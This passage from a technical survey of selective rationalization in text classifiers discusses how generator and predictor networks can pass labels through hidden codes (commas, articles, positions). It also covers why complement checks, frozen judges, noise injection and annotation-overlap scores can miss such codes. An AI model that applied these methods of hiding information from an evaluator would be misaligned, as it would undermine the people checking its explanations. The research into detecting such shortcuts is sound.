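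Chang and colleagues prove the general rule for a simplified case. If the factual generator selects a word in a share a of its reviews, the best counterfactual generator selects it in the same share of the other class's reviews, up to a limit of b, the share that contain the word. Its share is therefore min(a, b), and the factual generator does best by selecting words that are more common in its own class. The attacker in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* relies on the same limit.

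The proof ignores word order and assumes that words occur independently within each class. It also assumes that the generators select each word independently, so it doesn't cover codes that use positions or combinations of words. Copying should often work for these codes too. For example, a code that selects the first word can be copied because every review has a first word. But during training, the counterfactual generator has to learn each new code as it appears.

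The table compares CAR with RNP on beer reviews. The last two columns show how often people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for online tasks, correctly guessed both the sentiment and the aspect from the rationale. Random guesses would be right about 17% of the time.

| Aspect | RNP F1 | CAR F1 | People given RNP's rationale | People given CAR's rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 56.2 | 59.9 | 54% | 59% |
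| Aroma | 57.3 | 40.1 | 57% | 42% |
| Palate | 47.5 | 50.9 | 50% | 68% |

On hotel reviews, people were right 7 to 12 points more often with CAR's rationales for all three aspects. Each test used only 100 reviews, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Chang and colleagues chose the settings for each method by its score on the annotated reviews, which probably makes all the F1 scores too high.

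The palate result is the most relevant to codes. People identified the aspect about equally often from RNP's and CAR's rationales (80% and 75%), but they identified the sentiment 61% of the time from RNP's and 85% from CAR's. RNP evidently found the right topic but often selected words that didn't express the sentiment. A person can't read a punctuation code, so asking people to identify the sentiment is a better check for such codes than measuring overlap with annotated sentences.

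Chang and colleagues attribute the poor aroma result to annotated passages that mix praise and criticism. CAR selects only the praise or only the criticism for each class, then fills the remaining length with comments about other aspects. It made a similar error in a positive review of a beer's appearance, where it selected "really light body like water" as evidence for a negative rating, although the phrase describes how the beer feels in the mouth. The game requires the selected words to be more common in one class, but they don't have to be about the aspect being rated.

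### Objectives based on the complement

Comprehensiveness can also reward the selection of irrelevant words. In one example, the task was to name the relation between "software" and "company" in a sentence about working for a software company to pay off college loans. The introspective three-player model also selected "working" and "loans". Yu, Chang and colleagues suspect that such words correlate with the label in the dataset. If they do, leaving them in the complement helps the complement predictor, so the generator learns to select them.

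Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, propose an objective called MRD that should avoid this. It trains the generator to maximize the divergence between the prediction from the full text and the prediction from the complement:

D(P(Y|X) ‖ P(Y|Zᶜ))

Suppose a beer review is labeled for appearance but also praises the taste. Removing the praise for taste shouldn't change the probability of the label as long as the comments about appearance remain. The divergence stays at zero, as it does when the generator removes a comma. Only removing comments about appearance increases it. The generator also gains nothing by encoding the label in the words it selects, because the predictor trains on the full text and the complement but never on the rationale.

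With 10% of the words selected, MRD's average F1 over five runs was higher than RNP's on all six beer and hotel aspects. The gain was 5.7 points for appearance and 11.1 for palate, but only 1.0 for hotel cleanliness, where Storek and colleagues' noise injection did slightly better than MRD. With BERT, MRD's F1 for appearance was 54.6, compared with 25.2 for RNP. That gap of 29.4 points is much larger than the standard deviation of MRD's results, which was 8.8.

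The objective works poorly when the text repeats itself. If two sentences give the same verdict, removing one may barely change the prediction, so the generator gets little feedback until it removes both. MRD also no longer follows the select-then-predict design, because no part of it learns to predict from the rationale. Liu and colleagues report the rationales' overlap with annotations but not accuracy. A developer who wanted predictions based only on the rationale would have to train another predictor, which could still respond to patterns in the selection.

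*D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (2023) proposes a milder condition: the text left out may predict the label by itself, but it must add nothing once the rationale is known. This suits reviews with correlated ratings, because praise for the palate may predict a good aroma rating without adding anything to the comment on aroma. But if the predictor also gets information from which words the generator selects, the condition is equivalent to sufficiency. A rationale made only of commas would then satisfy it, if the choice of commas let the predictor reproduce the full text's probabilities.

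### What a comprehensive rationale can hide

A rationale can contain all the evidence even though the predictor ignores it. Zheng and colleagues extend their example of a hidden classifier so that the generator selects every informative word as well as the first word or two, which signal the label. The rationale looks complete, and the text left out contains no description that reveals the label, but the predictor can still rely on the opening cue alone. They point out that the extra words make the problem harder to notice.

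Their particular cue might not work in the three-player game. The complement has a gap of one word at the start for one class and at least two for the other, so a good complement predictor could learn to predict the class from the gap. A cue based on which word is selected would be harder to detect. For example, the generator could add "the" to the rationale for a positive label and "a" for a negative one, at varying positions. The predictor would receive the article, while the complement predictor would have to guess it from the words around the gap.

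Zheng and colleagues don't test whether training produces such cues. An ideal predictor would gain nothing from one if the rationale already contained all the evidence, but a real predictor may learn a simple cue sooner than the many ways people describe a beer. A researcher could check for this by swapping "the" for "a" in the rationale and seeing whether the prediction changes. Measuring the complement shows only what the generator left out, not which of the selected words the predictor used.

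A comprehensive rationale can also omit a word that determined the selection. In Puli and colleagues' deciding-bit example, a generator can read the deciding bit and select only the bit it points to, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the label. The complement contains the deciding bit and the irrelevant one, which together reveal nothing about the label, so it leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty. The rationale is therefore sufficient, compact and as comprehensive as possible, even though it omits the bit that determined what was selected.

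Puli and colleagues found the same weakness in their images of cats and dogs. They used ROAR, which removes the explanation and trains a classifier on what remains. A score of 0.69 means that the remainder contains no information about the label. A code based only on position scored 0.51, so ROAR detected the evidence left behind. But an explanation that selected the correct animal picture and omitted the color patch that determined the choice scored 0.69, the same as the complete explanation. Checking the complement can therefore expose a rationale that leaves out the evidence, but not one that includes the evidence and leaves out what determined its selection.

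## Tying the predictor to the full text

A comma can stand for a label only if the predictor learns to associate it with that label. In complete reviews, a comma is not evidence for either class, so several methods try to keep the predictor's response to each word close to what that word indicates in ordinary text. REAL-X does this with random masks, and A2R does it with an attention predictor. The methods below do it in other ways.

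### One encoder for both parts

FR, short for "folded rationalization", is the shared-encoder model that resisted a planted code better than RNP did. Liu, Wang and colleagues use a single recurrent network, the encoder, in two passes:

1. The encoder processes the whole review and produces a vector for each word. A linear layer turns each vector into a selection probability.
2. The same encoder processes the rationale. The model keeps the largest value in each dimension across the words, and a second linear layer turns the result into a label.

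In RNP, the predictor's encoder trains only on rationales, so it can adapt freely to a meaningless one, such as a comma. In FR, the predictor and generator share an encoder, so any change in how it responds to a comma also changes the vectors that the generator uses to select words from full reviews. Sharing also prevents a problem in RNP, where the predictor's encoder learned faster than the generator's and this made rationales worse.

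Liu, Wang and colleagues offer a proof that FR's predictor gives the same output for every rationale made only of uninformative tokens, once training reaches the best possible solution. If so, a comma and a full stop could not signal different labels. They argue that adding an uninformative token to a review leaves the prediction unchanged, so the other words must keep the same mask and the same vectors.

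Neither step follows, because two different masks can lead to the same prediction, and a linear layer that reduces a long vector to one probability can give the same result for many different vectors. A large enough shared encoder could store the review's verdict in each punctuation mark's vector on the first pass and distinguish a lone comma from a lone full stop on the second, which would give it a working code and perfect predictions. Liu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge only that their analysis concerns idealized models. Sharing the encoder probably makes codes harder to learn, but it doesn't rule them out. When Ruggeri and Signorelli planted a code in the model on HateXplain, its F1 collapsed.

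The printed examples of FR's failures are different. For a positive review of a hotel's cleanliness, FR selected comments about breakfast and friendly staff, which are positive but about the wrong aspect.

### A frozen judge

Distribution matching, a method from 2021, trains the predictor to agree with a classifier that reads the full text. It matches the two networks' outputs and aligns their internal features. Matching outputs can't by itself stop the selector and predictor from using a code, because a predictor that decodes a comma correctly gives the same answer as the full-text classifier.

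In *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues instead give the rationale itself to the full-text classifier. Their method, DAR, first trains this classifier, here called the judge, on complete reviews and then freezes it. The generator minimizes

H(Y, f(Z)) + H(Y, j(Z)) + penalties for length and breaks

where f is the ordinary predictor and j is the judge. The predictor minimizes only the first term.

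In the example of the thousand reviews, the comma code gives the predictor a loss of 0.47 bits. If the judge gives each label a probability of 50% when it receives a comma, its loss is 1 bit, for a total of 1.47. A phrase that indicates the right label 90% of the time gives each network a loss of 0.47 bits, or 0.94 in total. The generator should therefore select the phrase. But it can also select a comma along with the phrase as a signal. The comma needn't raise the judge's loss, and it lowers the predictor's loss if the generator's guess from the full review is more accurate than the phrase.

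The judge trains on complete texts but then has to score fragments, a weakness that Hase and colleagues described. Its output for a lone comma may be far from 50%, and because the judge is frozen, training can't correct the error. The generator could learn to select words for which the judge's output is too extreme.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also state a theorem that DAR's predictor will classify full texts correctly if all the losses reach their minimum. None of those losses includes the predictor's output for a full text, so a flexible predictor could minimize them all and still misclassify full texts. Their experiment is more convincing than the theorem, because it tests the predictor on full reviews, where one that relied on the presence of a dash would do poorly. DAR's predictor never trained on full reviews, yet it classified them well on most of the beer and hotel aspects, whereas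 RNP's predictor had failed on two of the three hotel aspects.

The table compares FR and DAR directly, which neither method's paper does. The two papers evidently share a setup, since they report identical scores for A2R and distribution matching. All three models use recurrent encoders of the same type.

| Aspect | Words selected | RNP F1 | FR F1 | DAR F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 18.4–18.7% | 72.3 | 82.8 | 79.8 |
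| Beer aroma | 15.0–15.4% | 58.1 | 73.4 | 74.4 |
| Beer palate | 12.1–13.4% | 65.5 | 67.0 | 66.6 |
| Hotel location | 8.8–9.8% | 47.1 | 57.1 | 56.0 |
| Hotel service | 11.0–11.5% | 33.5 | 44.8 | 48.4 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 10.5–11.0% | 31.6 | 38.7 | 39.5 |

Both methods beat RNP by about nine points on average and score almost the same as each other. DAR uses a third network, while FR uses one encoder fewer than RNP. These tables give no standard deviations, and RNP's aroma score varied by about ten points between runs in a later test. The 15-point gain on aroma is therefore less certain than it looks, but the gains across all six aspects are stronger evidence of an improvement.

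DAR's result with BERT is more striking. On beer appearance, F1 rose from 20.5 with RNP to 72.8 with DAR, while accuracy fell slightly, from 92.1% to 89.9%. DAR selected more words (18.7% against 15.8%), but that can explain only a few points of the F1 gain.

### Replacing selected words with noise

Storek and colleagues disturb the rationale on its way to the predictor. During training, their program replaces some of the selected words with random words from the vocabulary. It mostly replaces words with a low TF-IDF score, a measure that is high for words that are frequent in one text but rare in the collection. For a text of n words with scores wᵢ, the probability of replacing word i is

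p × n × (w_max − wᵢ) / Σⱼ (w_max − wⱼ)

where w_max is the highest score in the text. The average probability is p, which Storek and colleagues set between 0.05 and 0.3. A comma occurs in nearly every review, so its score is close to zero and its replacement probability is among the highest. The program also avoids inserting words that strongly indicate a label.

Suppose this noise removes the selected punctuation mark in a quarter of the thousand reviews. The predictor then has to guess in those cases, and the average loss of the comma code rises from 0.47 to 0.60 bits. A phrase built from distinctive words loses less, so training now favors it. But the generator can preserve the comma code by selecting more commas. If it selects five, the chance that the noise removes all of them is about one in a thousand. The noise doesn't affect a code based on position, because the replacement is in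 the same place as the original word.

Storek and colleagues tested the method on a version of A2R that used BERT and selected 20% of the words or sentences. BeerAdvocate had asked for its reviews to be withdrawn, so they also built a new benchmark from 50,000 IMDB reviews for training and validation and 2,000 annotated film reviews for testing. They averaged the results over five runs.

| Data | Accuracy without → with noise | F1 without → with noise |
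|---|---|---|
| Annotated film reviews | 84.0% → 85.7% | 36.4 → 38.6 |
| New film benchmark | 82.4% → 87.9% | 27.6 → 33.3 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 66.1% → 66.4% | 19.3 → 23.8 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 82.1% → 78.2% | 36.7 → 39.5 |

Freezing BERT's weights in the generator limits what the generator can learn. On the new benchmark, without noise, the frozen generator had a higher F1 than the trainable one (30.0 against 27.6), but with noise it had a lower F1 (30.5 against 33.3). This fits the idea that a powerful generator finds codes or other shortcuts and that noise makes them less useful.

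The method also discourages selecting common words that matter. In "the film is cast perfectly", the model trained with noise left out "film". The same could happen to "not", which is common enough to have a low score and can reverse a verdict.

Liu, Deng and colleagues see a more basic flaw. If the predictor does well because of an inserted word, the generator becomes more likely to repeat its original selection, even if that selection was poor. This can happen in a single training step. But the inserted words are random and chosen to be neutral, so they should help a poor selection about as often as they hurt it. The flaw probably adds noise to training more than it pushes the generator toward wrong words.

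In their own test with recurrent encoders and about 15% of the words selected, noise raised RNP's F1 by only 0.8 points on average over six aspects. *Breaking Free from MMI* reports the same RNP scores for beer appearance and aroma, but slightly lower scores for noise injection. The small effect is consistent with the frozen-generator result, since the generator has limited capacity in both cases.

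### Scoring the network's response

*Breaking Free from MMI* removes prediction accuracy from the generator's objective. The predictor trains as usual, but the generator minimizes

−log ‖Enc(Z)‖

where Enc(Z) is the vector that the predictor's encoder produces for the rationale and ‖·‖ is the vector's length, or norm. The generator is therefore rewarded for selecting words that produce a long vector.

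The idea comes from research on detecting unfamiliar inputs. A trained layer tends to respond to only some input directions. An input with features the network has learned lines up with those directions and produces a long output vector, while an unfamiliar input is nearly perpendicular to them and produces a short one. In the paper's toy example, a layer has four inputs, but the fourth has no effect on the output. Activating only the first input gives an output of length √3 (about 1.73), while activating only the fourth gives 0.

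The norm also addresses a weakness of cross-entropy, which hardly improves once the rationale contains most of the useful words. In a trained RNP predictor, the norm grew faster as the share of annotated words increased, so it still rewards the generator for selecting the remaining ones.

#### Does this remove the incentive to encode?

The norm objective removes part of the problem. Suppose a predictor has learned that a comma means "positive" and a full stop means "negative", and that both marks produce long vectors. Under RNP's objective, selecting a comma from a negative review increases the loss. Under the norm objective, the comma scores equally well in negative and positive reviews because the objective doesn't use the label. Selection no longer ties each mark to one class, so the learned association should weaken as the predictor continues to train.

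The predictor could still come to treat one class as the default. If "stale" produces a long vector, the generator will select it wherever it occurs and select filler from the other reviews. The predictor can then learn that filler means a good aroma. The norm also rewards whatever the predictor has learned, relevant or not, so an early preference for the wrong sentence could reinforce itself.

The paper doesn't test for label codes. It reports F1 over five runs, with recurrent encoders and about 15% of the words selected:

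| Aspect | RNP | Norm | Norm and cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 66.5 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Beer aroma | 65.8 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Hotel service | 46.8 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 35.6 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

The norm alone scores about as well as the random perturbations of VER, which Liu, Deng and colleagues tested in the same setup. The combined version scores best, but it puts cross-entropy back into the generator's objective, which again rewards the generator for encoding the label. Keeping the norm's protection against such codes means accepting the lower score.

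### Do stronger language models cure the problem?

Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, found that pretrained language models selected worse words than small recurrent networks, even though they understand text better. On a shortened set of beer reviews labeled for aroma, RNP's F1 was 44.9 with a three-layer recurrent network and 32.0 with BERT. FR's F1 fell from 53.7 to 39.5, so sharing the encoder didn't prevent the decline.

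Yuan and colleagues count a rationalization as a failure if the prediction is correct but the rationale overlaps little with the annotated words and consists largely of punctuation, prepositions, pronouns, articles and conjunctions. With a maximum overlap of 20% and a minimum of 50% such tokens, RNP with BERT failed on 12.4% of test reviews. Lowering the minimum to 30% raises the figure to 47.7%. The stricter figure is more informative because a random selection of words and punctuation from ordinary English would often pass the 30% threshold. They report that failures were much rarer with a recurrent encoder. The count shows that correct predictions often accompany nearly meaningless rationales, but not that these tokens conveyed the label to the predictor.

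#### Why the tokens become hard to tell apart

In each of BERT-base's 12 layers, every token's vector takes in information from the other tokens. Yuan and colleagues measured how much the vectors within a text differ by summing their variances across all dimensions. In BERT and two similar models, this total was much smaller after the last layer than in the middle ones. They call this token homogeneity. A generator that works from the last layer must choose between a comma and "stale" using similar vectors. It therefore easily selects meaningless tokens early in training, and a powerful predictor then learns to use them.

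This is plausible, but correlated ratings could also be a cause. Yuan and colleagues used reviews in which the ratings for different aspects are strongly correlated, and a BERT classifier trained on appearance was also better than a recurrent one at predicting the ratings for aroma and palate. Some of BERT's poor rationales may therefore be comments about other aspects.

#### Splitting the model in two

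Their method, PLMR, makes three changes:

- The first seven layers of BERT act as the generator and the remaining five as the predictor, so the selection happens before the vectors become so similar.
- The last two generator layers discard tokens in stages until the target share remains.
- The predictor also trains on the full text, and an extra term penalizes the model if the rationale predicts the label worse than the full text does.

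Write Lᵣ for the loss with the rationale and Lₓ for the loss with the full text. Apart from the penalties on length and breaks, PLMR minimizes

Lᵣ + Lₓ + λh(Lᵣ − Lₓ)

where h is an increasing function. Yuan and colleagues set λ to 1 and give h(x) = x as one suitable choice. With that choice the full-text loss cancels out, because Lᵣ + Lₓ + Lᵣ − Lₓ = 2Lᵣ. The tie to the full text then disappears, so it depends on using another function, such as the exponential they also mention. Even with a proper tie, a flexible predictor can learn to classify full reviews normally and still read a lone comma as a code, because the two kinds of input look so different.

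All the methods in the table use BERT, select 10% of the words and work with reviews of at most 120 tokens. Yuan and colleagues took the scores for RNP and FR from an earlier paper.

| Method | Appearance F1 | Aroma F1 | Palate F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 25.2 | 32.0 | 29.7 |
| FR | 31.8 | 39.5 | 33.7 |
| PLMR without the full-text terms | 55.0 | 59.5 | 47.1 |
| PLMR | 56.8 | 64.0 | 50.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from splitting the layers and discarding tokens in stages. The full-text terms add 1.8 to 4.5 points. Larger models brought little further gain. With about 20% of the words selected, F1 for appearance fell from 89.0 to 88.3 when moving from the base to the large version of BERT. With two similar models, it rose from 89.1 to 89.3 (ELECTRA) and from 87.5 to 89.0 (RoBERTa).

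The norm method scored 49.9 for appearance and 57.6 for aroma, using BERT and selecting about 10% of the words. *Breaking Free from MMI* compares these scores with the same RNP figures but doesn't mention removing long reviews, so the norm method's scores may not be comparable with PLMR's.

PLMR's design may also break the guarantee that unselected words can't reach the predictor. Yuan and colleagues describe the rationale as masked words, but the later layers of BERT normally receive vectors from the earlier ones. If PLMR's predictor receives such vectors, each already contains information from the whole review. The vector for a selected comma could then contain the verdict, so the selector wouldn't need a code to pass it on.

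### Asking a language model for the rationale

Another approach is to ask a large language model to label a review and quote the words that support the label. *Breaking Free from MMI* tried this with two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one given two worked examples and the other fine-tuned on the class labels.

| Aspect | Norm F1 | Fine-tuned Llama F1 | Llama with two examples F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 72.7 | 60.2 | 15.7 |
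| Beer aroma | 68.7 | 59.8 | 20.6 |
| Hotel service | 48.6 | 53.3 | 48.3 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 39.8 | 39.9 | 41.1 |

These scores don't show which approach is better, because nothing controlled how much Llama quoted. The fine-tuned version had higher precision and lower recall than the norm method on all four aspects. Its precision and recall imply that it selected about 10% of the words for appearance, 11% for aroma, 6% for service and 5% for cleanliness, while the norm method selected about 15% for each aspect. When given two examples, Llama sometimes quoted praise for a beer's taste when the task was appearance. Liu, Niu and colleagues likewise describe their attacker method as comparable to or better than the same model. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024, so neither comparison indicates what the much stronger models of 2026 could do.

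The task is also different because, in the printed examples, Llama processes the whole review and then outputs the label before the quotation. There is no separate predictor, so the quotation can't serve as a code for one. But the label can depend on words outside the quotation, so the quotation is a post-hoc explanation, like the word lists from Llama 3 that often left out the instruction to swap two adjectives.

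### What overlap with annotations leaves untested

Nearly all the evidence for these repairs is that the rationales overlap with words people marked. Liu, Deng and colleagues concede that this may not be a perfect measure, and it can miss label codes. For example, a rationale of 20 words might include 15 of the 25 that annotators marked, for an F1 of 67%. If the generator replaces one of the five unmarked words with a comma when it expects a positive label and a full stop when it expects a negative one, the F1 stays at 67%, but the predictor may now base its output on that punctuation mark. DAR's judge and EVAL-X would both accept this rationale because the other words support the label.

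The beer annotations can't reveal a default class either, because they include so few negative reviews that a generator could select filler from every negative review and lose very little F1. The hotel annotations are balanced, with 101 positive and 99 negative reviews for service, but 200 reviews are too few to reliably detect differences of a few points.

Storek and colleagues also report two faithfulness scores. On their new benchmark, adding noise changed sufficiency (lower is better) from −0.03 to −0.04 and comprehensiveness (higher is better) from 0.03 to 0.04. These changes are too small to matter, and a rationale that successfully encoded the label would also get a good sufficiency score. The low comprehensiveness means that deleting the rationale barely changed the prediction, probably because long film reviews repeat their verdict.

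Yuan and colleagues come closer to what is needed by counting as failures the correct predictions made from nearly empty rationales. They report this count for RNP but not for PLMR.
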